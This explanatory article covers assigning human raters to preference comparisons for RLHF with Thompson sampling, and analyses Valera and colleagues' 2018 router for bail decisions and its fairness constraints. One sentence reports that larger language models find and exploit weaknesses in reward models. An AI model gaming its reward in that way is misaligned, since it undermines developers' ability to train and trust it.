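# Assigning human raters to preference comparisons with Thompson sampling

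## What problem does assigning raters solve?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to compare answers. In each comparison, a rater (also called an annotator, labeller or worker) reads a prompt and two responses written by AI models, and picks the better one. These choices form preference data, which developers use to train new models and evaluate finished ones. The organiser has to decide which rater gets each comparison. Some raters judge well and some badly, but at the start of a project nobody knows which are which.

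The simplest way to assign comparisons to raters is at random. In 2018, Isabel Valera, Adish Singla and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez developed an algorithm that assigns cases to judges and other expert decision-makers based on the leanings it learns from each expert's past decisions. Whether such an algorithm, called a router, would help with preference data depends on how developers use the data, how they already pick raters, and why raters disagree.

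### From a choice to a trained model

For training purposes, a preference comparison comes down to a prompt, two responses and a winner. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take their running example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the second answer. As Lambert points out in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the winner is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Developers accept such limited information because people find it much easier to judge two answers than to write an ideal one.

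The standard way to train a model on people's choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on answers that their raters had written. The raters then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with its output layer replaced so that it gives a single number, the score of a response. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its responses earned higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began.

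The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links scores to choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the difference is 1, e^(−1) is 0.368, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.368, or 0.73. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training fits the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice, which here is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Because the probabilities depend only on score differences, adding ten to every score changes none of them, so choices alone cannot show how good a response is in absolute terms.

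The formula also has no term for the rater, so it assumes that all raters judge by the same set of scores and with equal noise. Statisticians have extended it with terms for each rater's reliability and bias.

Developers can skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same formula to the language model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the model's probabilities before this training. The raters' choices are still the only evidence of quality, and their mistakes affect the language model directly rather than through a reward model.

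### What people still judge in 2026

Much of the training that once needed human raters no longer does. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, and the developer rewards the model for passing. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers increasingly write rubrics for open-ended tasks. A rubric lists explicit criteria, and a language model marks each one separately and combines the marks into a score. Language models also compare responses. On 300 comparisons in *TaP* (2025), human and model labels agreed around 80% of the time, and 90% for one pairing.

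Developers have reduced their reliance on human choices to different degrees. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced the conventional reward model by having the language model judge responses against rubrics, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses automatic checkers for logic and code. For everything that can't be checked, it uses a reward model trained on pairs of responses. NVIDIA relies on preferences more heavily. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes using RLHF to train chat quality and to keep the model helpful while it trains on other skills. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), released in October, the company collected new preference data and trained a separate chat model, mainly by RLHF, from which the final Super model then learned. Some of these reward models were trained on human votes. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) learned partly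 from a dataset by paid raters and partly from Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots.

The largest closed developers publish less. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says it obtains "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" through data platforms, according to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that records such documents. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

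The comparisons left for people are mostly ones that no program can check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot all count. The right answer in such comparisons is the hardest to settle, which makes a router's job harder and bad labels more harmful. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger language models increasingly find and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and some of those weaknesses presumably come from the raters.

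### How developers pick raters today

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Lambert says the buyer usually contracts with a vendor who supplies the raters. The two agree on long instructions, and the data arrive in weekly batches. A smaller contract, at around $500,000, runs for six weeks. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

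Developers screen raters before they start work. Ouyang and colleagues used a test to choose about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that one criterion was a soft cut-off for candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Such a cut-off favours people who judge as the researchers do, which may not be the same as judging well. For Llama 2, Meta tested candidates on its guidelines, sensitive topics, and reading and writing. However, *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no figures on how many raters there were or who they were, and could not confirm that the tests applied to the people who supplied preferences. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, gives more detail. Its raters passed qualification tasks and then a pilot round of 100 gold items, which are tasks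 whose right answer the organisers had settled beforehand. Only staff of the research institute NASK who had extra training received prompts on controversial or toxic subjects.

The other common approach is to choose who is in the rater pool. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, hired through the vendors Scale AI and Translated. They sent science prompts to people with a relevant degree, programming prompts to people who had worked as software engineers, and prompts in other languages to fluent speakers. MultiPref, another public dataset, used 227 raters. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each of its comparisons went to two people with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) did not seek expertise, because its aim was to record how people differ. Its 3,603 raters in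 five countries, paid $28 to $90 an hour, followed their own opinions without a rubric.

These are all coarse forms of assignment. They use credentials and an entrance test to decide who gets in and which pool sees which prompts. Developers tend to use a rater's later votes only to clean the data. Wang and colleagues collected three to five votes per comparison, kept the three that lay closest together, and dropped the comparison if even those were more than two steps apart on a scale from −3 to 3. By then the developer has paid for the discarded votes. A router would use a rater's past votes earlier, to decide who gets the next comparison. The gain would be largest where each comparison gets a single vote, because no second vote can correct a mistake. *ResponseRank* treats a single vote as the typical case.

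### How often raters disagree, and in what way

Raters disagreed on roughly a quarter of comparisons in several studies. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters who compared summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on 95% when they had discussed the cases. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among their screened raters and 77.3% in a second group that had not taken a screening test, so screening did not visibly increase agreement. Human agreement in *TaP* was close to 80%.

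Raters are less likely to agree unanimously when there are more of them or more options. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four options for each sample. All three agreed on 39% of samples, exactly two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Two of the three raters picked at random would therefore agree about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they were guessing. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label single conversation turns rather than pairs, and reports full agreement on about a quarter of the items.

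The Bradley–Terry model predicts some of this disagreement even when raters are careful. Two raters who each independently prefer A with probability 0.73 agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). To reach 73% agreement, each would have to pick the higher-scoring response 84% of the time. An agreement rate between 70% and 80% is therefore compatible with fairly careful raters judging close comparisons.

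Raters may also disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes in two public datasets and found that raters had opposite preferences, and more than slight ones, in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 and 0.39 respectively. (Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for their own dataset, but they computed it after removing some votes in a clean-up.) Among the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand, response length played a part in 38% for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2, while errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%. Over three quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, so a router that treats every dissenting vote as a mistake would be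 wrong about most of them.

Raters can differ in both reliability and bias. Reliability is how strongly a rater's choices follow the difference in quality. A rater who skims might choose a sound answer over one with a serious factual error 65 times in 100, where a careful reader would do so 95 times, and the skimmer's mistakes would follow no pattern. Bias is a systematic preference unrelated to quality, such as consistently choosing the longer response whenever the two differ much in length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this preference for length among the common errors in preference data. It distinguishes both low reliability and bias from ambiguity, where one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too wordy, but neither is mistaken.

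Having several people judge the same comparison reduces scattered errors, which tend to cancel, but doesn't remove biases the raters share. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, agreement would have risen to 81%. The disagreements were therefore partly correlated, either because the raters shared a bias or because they found the same comparisons hard. Averaging across raters can also hide bias. Wang and colleagues report a mean preference of −0.003 on their scale and conclude that position bias, a tendency to prefer the response shown first or second, is low. That is true of the dataset as a whole, but the mean could be the same if half the raters favoured the first response and half favoured the second.

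### Trying out a rater nobody knows

Suppose for now that comparisons have right answers. Rater A has answered 18 of 20 gold items correctly, rater B has answered 4 of 5 correctly, and rater C has just joined. Which rater should get the next comparison?

Exploitation means picking the rater with the best record so far, which here is always A. But C may be better than A, and exploitation alone would never reveal it. Exploration means giving C work to find out, which loses right answers if C turns out to be poor. Regret is the total value lost to both kinds of mistake, over all rounds, compared with a router that had every rater's true quality from the start. If A is right 86% of the time and C would be right 95% of the time, sending a thousand comparisons to A gives a regret of 90 right answers.

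Thompson sampling balances the two. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* summarize the method as follows: "Sample a plausible world from your beliefs, then act optimally within it." The slides use it to choose which responses to show a user, while here it chooses the rater. The beliefs about each rater are a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the rater's unknown rate of right answers, given the data so far. A Beta distribution is convenient for right-or-wrong data. It starts as Beta(1, 1), which makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each right answer then adds one to the first number, and each wrong answer adds one to the second. For every new comparison, the router draws one value from each rater's posterior and assigns the comparison to the rater with the highest draw.

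| Rater | Gold items right | Posterior | Mean | One draw | Chance of getting the next comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | Beta(19, 3) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 70% |
| B | 4 of 5 | Beta(5, 2) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 18% |
| C | none yet | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 12% |

C's draw is the highest here, so C gets the comparison despite having the lowest mean. C's draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so if the larger of the other two draws is m, C beats it with probability 1 − m. On average, C wins with probability one minus the expected value of m. The probability that A's and B's draws both fall below x is (210x¹⁹ − 399x²⁰ + 190x²¹)(6x⁵ − 5x⁶), and the area under that curve from 0 to 1 equals one minus the expected value of m. That area is 0.121, so C gets roughly one comparison in eight.

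The share then changes quickly. If C gets a first gold item right, the posterior becomes Beta(2, 1) and C's chance of receiving the next one rises to 22%. If C gets it wrong, the chance drops to 2%. A's posterior already reflects twenty answers, so one more hardly shifts it. The method needs no separate setting for how much to explore because a wide posterior produces scattered draws, occasionally a very high one, and the scatter shrinks as answers come in.

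The calculation works because each answer to a gold item is marked right or wrong. Answers to ordinary comparisons, "A" or "B", are not marked, so a router that counts right answers would have nothing to count. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives this lack of marking as a reason why the usual methods of monitoring raters fail for preference data.

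## How does the original method assign experts to decisions?

*Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2018) describes a method for assigning experts to any stream of yes-or-no decisions, such as which pedestrians to stop or which academic papers to accept. Its main example is bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant stays in jail or goes free. The method learns about each expert from the expert's decisions, without anyone marking them right or wrong. It can do this because it is given the risk of each case in advance.

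### Judges as thresholds

Each defendant has a probability p of reoffending if released, which depends on facts such as the current charge and previous offences. The defendant also belongs to one of two groups, for example Black or white. Each judge has a threshold, θ, for each group and jails a defendant if p is at or above the threshold for that defendant's group. The model represents a judge's bias by where these thresholds lie. A judge with thresholds of 0.6 for white defendants and 0.4 for Black defendants would release a white defendant with a risk of 0.5 but jail a Black defendant with the same risk.

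All judges see the same true p, so a harsh judge and a lenient judge rank the defendants within a group identically, even though they apply different thresholds. In practice, a machine learning model trained on past cases would have to supply p.

Jailing a defendant with risk p is worth p − c, and releasing one is worth 0. The constant c is the harm of detention, measured in crimes prevented. If c is 0.5, jailing a defendant with a risk of 0.7 is worth 0.2, and jailing one with a risk of 0.4 is worth −0.1. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is to jail everyone whose risk is at least c.

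A judge whose threshold differs from c makes mistakes only on defendants whose risk lies between the two. If c is 0.5 and the judge's threshold is 0.3, the judge wrongly jails people with risks between 0.3 and 0.5 but decides correctly about everybody else. The router can therefore get good decisions from a poor judge by assigning that judge cases outside this range.

### Matching judges to defendants

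In each round there are m decisions to take and n judges to take them, and no judge may take more than one. The router gives every possible pairing a weight, which is p − c if that judge would jail that defendant and 0 otherwise. Here are the weights for three judges and two defendants from the same group, with c at 0.5:

| Judge's threshold | Defendant with risk 0.7 | Defendant with risk 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
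| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The router could send the first defendant to the harshest judge and the second to the most lenient, for a total of 0.2. Both judges then decide as an ideal judge would, though neither has the ideal threshold. Random assignment averages 0.1 over the six possible assignments.

Finding the assignment with the highest total weight is a standard problem called maximum weighted bipartite matching. The router can solve it exactly without trying every assignment, in time that Valera and colleagues describe as quadratic. If the router knows all the thresholds, it can solve each round separately.

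### Learning a threshold from decisions

A new judge's threshold could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the judge releases a defendant with a risk of 0.35, the threshold must be above 0.35. If the judge then jails someone with a risk of 0.7, the threshold can be at most 0.7. Releasing a defendant with a risk of 0.5 narrows the interval to between 0.5 and 0.7. Jailing someone with a risk of 0.9 would add no information, because any threshold in the interval leads to that decision. The router keeps a separate interval for each judge and group, and doesn't need data on whether defendants went on to reoffend.

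The model does not allow for inconsistent decisions. If the same judge later released someone with a risk of 0.75, the threshold would have to be both above 0.75 and at most 0.7, so the interval would be empty.

The router also needs a probability distribution over the interval. Suppose it starts with a Beta(a, b) prior, and past decisions put the threshold between L and H. Each decision only rules values in or out, so Bayes' rule keeps the shape of the prior inside the interval and removes everything outside. The posterior is a truncated Beta distribution, with a density proportional to

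θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1), for θ between L and H.

The formula in the paper is different. Its density is proportional to

(H − θ)^(a−1) (θ − L)^(b−1),

which squeezes a whole Beta curve into the interval and swaps a and b. With a uniform prior, where a and b are both 1, the two formulas agree and every value in the interval is equally likely. With other priors they can be far apart. Take a Beta(5, 5) prior, which favours thresholds near 0.5, and a judge who has jailed one defendant with a risk of 0.4. The truncated distribution has a mean of 0.31, because the prior still pulls towards the top of the interval. The printed formula gives 0.20, the exact middle. Both formulas get the limits of the interval right, so a router using either one would still learn, but only the truncated Beta is the true posterior.

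The router then applies Thompson sampling to whole assignments. At the start of each round, it draws one value for each threshold, computes the weights from these draws, and solves the matching problem.

### Why a best guess is not enough

The router could instead use its best estimate of each threshold, such as the mean. Valera and colleagues prove that this can produce linear regret, meaning the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their proof uses two judges and one defendant per round, and works as follows with a uniform prior.

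Suppose detention does no harm, so c is 0 and jailing is always worth p. Risks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The router has the correct threshold for judge 1, which is 0.25. Judge 2 has a threshold of 0 and would jail everyone, which is ideal here. But the router has no information about judge 2, so it estimates that judge's threshold at 0.5, the mean of the prior.

No defendant's risk reaches 0.5, so under the router's estimate judge 2 would release everybody, and the router gives judge 2 a weight of 0 every time. Judge 1's weight is p for risks of at least 0.25 and 0 for lower ones, and ties go to judge 1. Judge 2 therefore never gets a case, and the estimate never changes. Judge 1's decisions are worth 0.1875 per round on average, while judge 2's would have been worth 0.25. The loss is 0.0625 per round, or 62.5 over 1,000 rounds and 125 over 2,000.

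Thompson sampling avoids this problem. If a defendant has a risk of 0.2, the threshold drawn for judge 2 falls below 0.2 one time in five. Judge 2 then has a weight of 0.2 against judge 1's 0, and gets the case. Judge 2 jails the defendant, so the top of the interval for judge 2's threshold drops from 1 to 0.2, which means judge 2 will jail anybody with a risk of 0.2 or more. Averaged over all risks, judge 2 gets a first case in one round out of 16.

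The expected total loss is 1.0, no matter how many rounds follow. On average, 0.83 of this loss comes from the wait for judge 2's first case. After that, if the top of the interval is H, the expected future loss equals H. The average H after the first case is 0.17.

The appendix treats an estimate of 0 separately. In that case, c is 1, so jailing always does harm, and judge 2 would jail nobody. The router loses 1/8 per round by sticking with judge 1. The paper gives the loss as T/8 times the estimate, which would be zero, but the argument holds once this error is corrected. The argument also requires regret to be a total, but the paper formally defines it from average utility per decision, and an average cannot keep growing with the number of rounds.

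### What the regret bound promises

Valera and colleagues state that the expected regret of Thompson sampling grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Four times as many rounds would then at most double the total regret, so the regret per round would keep falling.

They derive this from a general theorem for reinforcement learning by Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. They treat each round as a one-step problem, where the state is the set of defendants, the action is a complete assignment and the reward is the round's utility. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

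S √(K T log(SKT)),

where K is the number of possible assignments and S is the number of different sets of defendants that could appear.

With 20 decisions and 60 judges, K is 60 × 59 × … × 41, or about 10³⁴. Even without S, the logarithm and the constant, which would be expected only to increase it, the bound after 1,000 rounds is about 3 × 10¹⁸. If utility is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 per round, no router could lose more than 1,000 over those rounds, even by making the worst possible assignment every time. The bound would fall below this trivial limit of 1 per round only after about 10³⁴ rounds.

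*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) gives a tighter bound that replaces S with its square root, but the bound still grows with the square root of the number of actions, which is the problematic term. S is also a problem because it is finite only when the defendants' features are discrete, as Valera and colleagues note, and the risks in their synthetic experiment are continuous.

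Osband and colleagues bound the regret averaged over the prior, so regret may exceed the bound for an unusually difficult pool of judges. Their proof also requires draws from the true posterior, which the printed formula provides only when the prior is uniform.

The bound is so loose because it assumes the router must learn about each assignment separately. The router has only 120 unknowns to learn, two thresholds for each of 60 judges, and it gets 20 decisions per round, which over 1,000 rounds averages 167 decisions per threshold. The real regret is probably far smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show how small.

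### Adding a fairness constraint

Valera and colleagues also require disparate impact to stay below a tolerance, α. They define disparate impact as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the beneficial outcome, which here is release. They say the method can handle two other common definitions of fairness, equality of opportunity and disparate mistreatment, in a similar way.

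This definition of disparate impact compares release rates regardless of the groups' risks. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) instead adjusts for differences in the risk of misconduct before trial. It attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to disparate impact in this sense. The method works because the courts there assign defendants to judges almost at random, which would no longer be true if a router assigned the cases.

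When one group has a higher average risk, a single threshold produces unequal release rates, so the best rule that satisfies the constraint uses a different threshold for each group. The router computes how many defendants in each group that rule would release, then searches for the most valuable assignment that comes close to those numbers. Suppose a round has ten defendants from each group, the target is five releases in each, and the tolerance α is 0.1. The router may then release between four and six people in each group. If it releases four in one and six in the other, the release rates differ by 20 percentage points, twice the tolerance.

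To solve this problem, Valera and colleagues turn it into a bounded colour matching problem, in which every pairing of an expert with a decision has a colour and there is a maximum number of pairings of each colour. The four colours here are Black and jailed, Black and released, white and jailed, and white and released. Because the limits are all maximums, they express a minimum of four releases out of ten as a maximum of six jailings.

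The matching algorithm comes from *Bi-Criteria and Approximation Algorithms for Restricted Matchings* (Mastrolilli and Stamoulis, 2013). It first solves an easier version of the problem in which a defendant can be split between judges. It then drops the limits on each colour's pairings one by one, but only when the remaining pairings could exceed that limit by at most one. This leaves chains and loops of judges and defendants. Each chain or loop splits into two sets of valid pairings, and the algorithm keeps the more valuable set, which has at least half the value. The final assignment is therefore worth at least half as much as the best one and exceeds each colour's limit by at most one pairing.

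These guarantees are weak for bail decisions. In a group of ten, one extra release changes the release rate by 10 percentage points, which is ten times the tolerance when α is 0.01. The guarantee of half the best value also assumes that every pairing has a positive value, but jailing a low-risk defendant has a negative one. Adding 0.5 to every value makes them positive but leaves the guarantee too weak to be useful. If the best assignment of 20 defendants is worth 1.6, it is worth 11.6 after the shift, and half of that is 5.8, which corresponds to an original value of −4.2. The algorithm also doesn't guarantee that every defendant is assigned a judge, so a maximum on jailings no longer ensures a minimum number of releases. Mastrolilli and Stamoulis mention other methods that get arbitrarily close to the best value when the number of limits is fixed, as it is here.

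The pool of judges has to be large and varied. Valera and colleagues assume at least twice as many judges as decisions. For each group, at least m(1 − α) judges must have thresholds below c, and at least m(1 − α) must have thresholds at or above it. With 20 decisions and an α of 0.1, that means at least 18 harsh and 18 lenient judges. A pool in which every judge had the ideal threshold c would not qualify, because no threshold would be below c. If a round has no feasible assignment, Valera and colleagues suggest adding experts, taking fewer cases or assigning that round at random.

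A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that published the paper, objected to the whole idea. The reviewer presumed that the router would meet the constraint by sending defendants of one race to harsh judges and those of the other to lenient ones, and called this "pretty clearly discriminatory". The authors proposed requiring both groups to face harsh and lenient judges at similar rates. The reviewer replied that one group would then get the harshest judges within each category. The published paper does not include the proposed requirement.

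For unknown thresholds, the original method combines the constraint with Thompson sampling, and the paper again states a square-root regret bound. The proof is for a version in which penalties replace the limits. The paper treats the two versions as equivalent, but that isn't guaranteed when the router has to choose among whole assignments.

### What the simulations found

Valera and colleagues first tested the router on synthetic data, using 1,000 rounds of 20 decisions, 60 judges and c = 0.5. They drew risks from Beta(3, 5) for the lower-risk group (mean 0.38) and from Beta(4, 3) for the higher-risk group (mean 0.57). The judges' thresholds for the lower-risk group came from Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts a third of judges below 0.25 and a third above 0.75. Their thresholds for the higher-risk group came from Beta(5, 5) and were mostly near 0.5.

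The router beat random assignment on both utility and disparate impact, even when it had to learn the thresholds. When it knew them, it came close to the ideal rule. The paper shows these results only as bar charts, but the stated distributions are enough to calculate the utility of the ideal rule and of random assignment. Without a fairness constraint, the ideal rule yields 0.068 per decision and random assignment 0.032. About three-quarters of that difference comes from the lower-risk group, where the simulated judges are so extreme. With more moderate judges there would be much less to gain, which partly answers another NeurIPS reviewer's question about where the improvement came from.

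The same reviewer asked how the authors had measured disparate impact in the experiments. The paper's formula for a single round divides the difference between the numbers of people who benefit in each group by the total number of defendants. If each group has ten people, and six are released from one and four from the other, the formula gives 0.1, although the release rates differ by 0.2. In the synthetic data, a threshold of 0.5 for everyone would jail 23% of one group and 66% of the other, a gap of 0.43. The chart's scale stops at 0.25, so the authors probably plotted the smaller measure. If so, the true gaps would be about twice as large as the chart shows, but the comparison with random assignment still holds.

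The second experiment used data on real defendants but simulated the judges. ProPublica, a news organisation, had compiled records of people screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with a risk-assessment tool called COMPAS. The records include whether each person reoffended within two years, but not which judge decided the case. Valera and colleagues trained a logistic regression on a quarter of the data to estimate risk, and divided the rest into 197 rounds of 20 defendants. They simulated 60 judges who all used these risk estimates, which guaranteed that the model's central assumption held.

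In one scenario, no judge was biased. In the other, half the judges had a threshold for Black defendants that was 1.2 times their threshold for white defendants. A higher threshold means more leniency under the paper's original definition, so these judges would favour Black defendants. However, this part of the paper redefines the decision as release instead of jail, so it is unclear which group the judges were meant to favour.

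With unbiased judges, the router again did better than random assignment on utility and disparate impact, including when utility was based on who had actually reoffended. The router reduced disparate impact by releasing fewer white defendants, because the utility function penalises releasing people who are likely to reoffend more than jailing people who are not. This explanation appears in the published version but not in the May 2018 preprint. The published version also reports that the approximate matching sometimes increased utility by breaking the fairness constraint. That may explain why, as a reviewer noticed, the router with known thresholds sometimes scored higher than the supposedly optimal rule.

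The authors used the biased judges to test how often a sufficiently fair assignment was possible in a round. They conclude that diverse pools make fairness easier to achieve, and that the router can ensure it even when half the judges are biased. The chart is hard to check because its axis shows the probability that a round is feasible, while its caption describes the probability that it isn't. The NeurIPS reviewer who objected to assigning judges by race found the result unsurprising. With 60 judges and 20 decisions, the 30 unbiased judges can take every case. Real courts rarely have spare judges, and if there are only as many judges as cases, the biased judges have to decide cases too.

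### Do real judges fit the model?

The authors acknowledge that experts may differ in how well they predict, that they may learn over time, and that groups make some decisions jointly. They say that getting data on real, identified judges is a priority for future work.

Evidence from real judges supports part of the model. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They first set aside the decisions that no good simple model could explain, which made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. Small decision trees then reproduced 75% to 100% of the rest. Most magistrates are therefore predictable enough for a router to learn something about them.

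The magistrates don't seem to share one ranking of defendants, though. Age, previous warrants and certain types of crime mattered to magistrates in general, but they varied widely in how much weight they gave these factors and which others they considered. Judges 4 and 9 disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Different magistrates reached the same decision on similar cases only about 55% of the time. Different thresholds could explain the low agreement, but not why magistrates rely on different facts.

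The same magistrate decided similar cases alike 76% of the time. Similar cases are not identical, and some of the inconsistency came from information missing from the court data. But a router would lack that information too, and would soon encounter decisions that left its interval empty. It would need a model in which a judge may decide either way when a case is near the threshold.

Judges also differ in skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of bail judges did worse than a risk algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, and that most judges chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A router would gain a lot from finding those judges, but the 2018 model cannot represent them, because every judge in it has the same information and uses it equally well.

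### Later work

Researchers have since relaxed several of these assumptions, usually one or two at a time. In *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online*, Sun, Ramirez and colleagues (2019) choose among a fixed set of experts as decisions arrive, and aim for similar error rates across groups. They run a separate copy of their algorithm for each group and each correct label, and prove that approximate fairness adds little regret.

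Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, allow for experts with different strengths and biases. They train a classifier together with a second model that decides when to hand a case to people, and to whom. On a dataset of offensive language labelled by crowdworkers, the combined system was more accurate than the classifier alone and two earlier methods of allocating tasks. The dataset links each label to the real, anonymised worker who gave it, whereas the 2018 experiments had to simulate their judges. But training requires the correct label for each example, along with the experts' past answers.

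*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) focuses on dividing cases among several experts who each have a limited workload, and it uses synthetic experts for testing. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the 2024 method relies on advance estimates of the experts' errors, so it does not explore. As cases arrive, the method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* learns how accurate a language model is at each confidence level, but it does not learn how good each human reviewer is.

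The most similar practical system comes from Kenya, where courts send some civil cases to mediators before trial. *SMaRT* (2026) describes a system for matching these cases to mediators. Mediators differ in how often they help the parties settle, and each can handle only a limited number of cases at once. The system estimates each mediator's contribution with the value-added models that researchers use to evaluate teachers. It can measure mediators' success directly because settlements are observable.

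*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) comes closest to doing what Valera and colleagues left for future work. Its method learns which agents are good at which kinds of task as the tasks arrive, and keeps each agent's workload within a long-run limit. Its authors say they know of no earlier work that combines these features. The 2018 router also learned while assigning cases and limited each judge to one case per round, but it could learn only a threshold for each judge.

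## What changes when the decision is a preference comparison?

Like the router for bail cases, a router for preference data would assign a stream of two-way decisions to a limited pool of people and learn about those people as it went. But the 2018 method required the risk of each case in advance, and preference data has no equivalent.

### Which parts carry over

Comparing the two settings requires a model of a rater, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only two additions for this. If d is the quality of the first response minus the quality of the second, then

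P(rater picks the first response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βd + b))).

β is the rater's reliability, and b is the rater's bias towards whichever response appears first, measured in logits (units of log odds). A rater with β = 1 and b = 1 picks the first of two equally good responses 73% of the time.

That rater is evenly split only when the second response is better by 1. In general, a rater is evenly split at d = −b/β, and this switching point corresponds to a judge's threshold. If the switching point stays fixed while β increases, the rater's choices change more abruptly around it. At infinite reliability, the rater always picks the first response above that point and the second below it, which is how judges in the 2018 model respond to risk. In these terms, Valera and colleagues model experts who are all infinitely reliable and differ only in bias.

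| Bail decisions | Preference data | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with one case per round | Rater with limited hours | Yes |
| Defendant | Comparison | Mostly, but several raters can judge the same comparison |
| Risk of reoffending, given in advance | Quality difference d | No, because d is unknown |
| Threshold for each group | Bias b for each group or feature | Yes, once the model allows for noise |
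| Equal ability | Reliability β, different for each rater | No |
| Decision to jail or release | Label for training | Partly, because the developer can reinterpret it |
| Defendant's group | Group that the responses concern | Weakly |

The last correspondence is weak because a defendant belongs to a group and lives with the decision, while a comparison involves no such person. A response may describe a religion or use a regional dialect, and a rater may consistently choose against it for that reason. The router could learn a separate bias for each group, as the 2018 router learned separate thresholds. But the people affected are those the trained model later serves or describes, and choosing a response gives nobody an outcome comparable to release.

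### The value of an assignment is unknown

The 2018 router could calculate the value of either decision in advance, so only the judge's threshold was uncertain.

For a comparison, the natural equivalent is the chance that the rater picks the better response. Calculating it requires d, but the sign of d already shows which response is better, so a router that had d would not need the rater.

A preference label alone doesn't show whether the rater was careful. Suppose a new rater is equally likely to be careful, picking the better response 95% of the time, or to be guessing. If the router gives each response an even chance of being better, the answer "A" leaves those odds unchanged, because careful raters and guessers both pick A half the time. If an existing reward model gives A a 90% chance of being better, the answer "A" raises the chance that the rater is careful to 63%, and "B" lowers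 it to 22%. The router's estimate of the rater then depends on the reward model, and would fall when the rater correctly rejects one of the model's mistakes.

### Raters differ in skill

Valera and colleagues left unequal ability among judges to future work, citing "a number of non trivial challenges". In their model, the router can assign a poor judge cases from the range of risks where that judge decides well, but an unreliable rater has no similar range of comparisons that are safe to assign.

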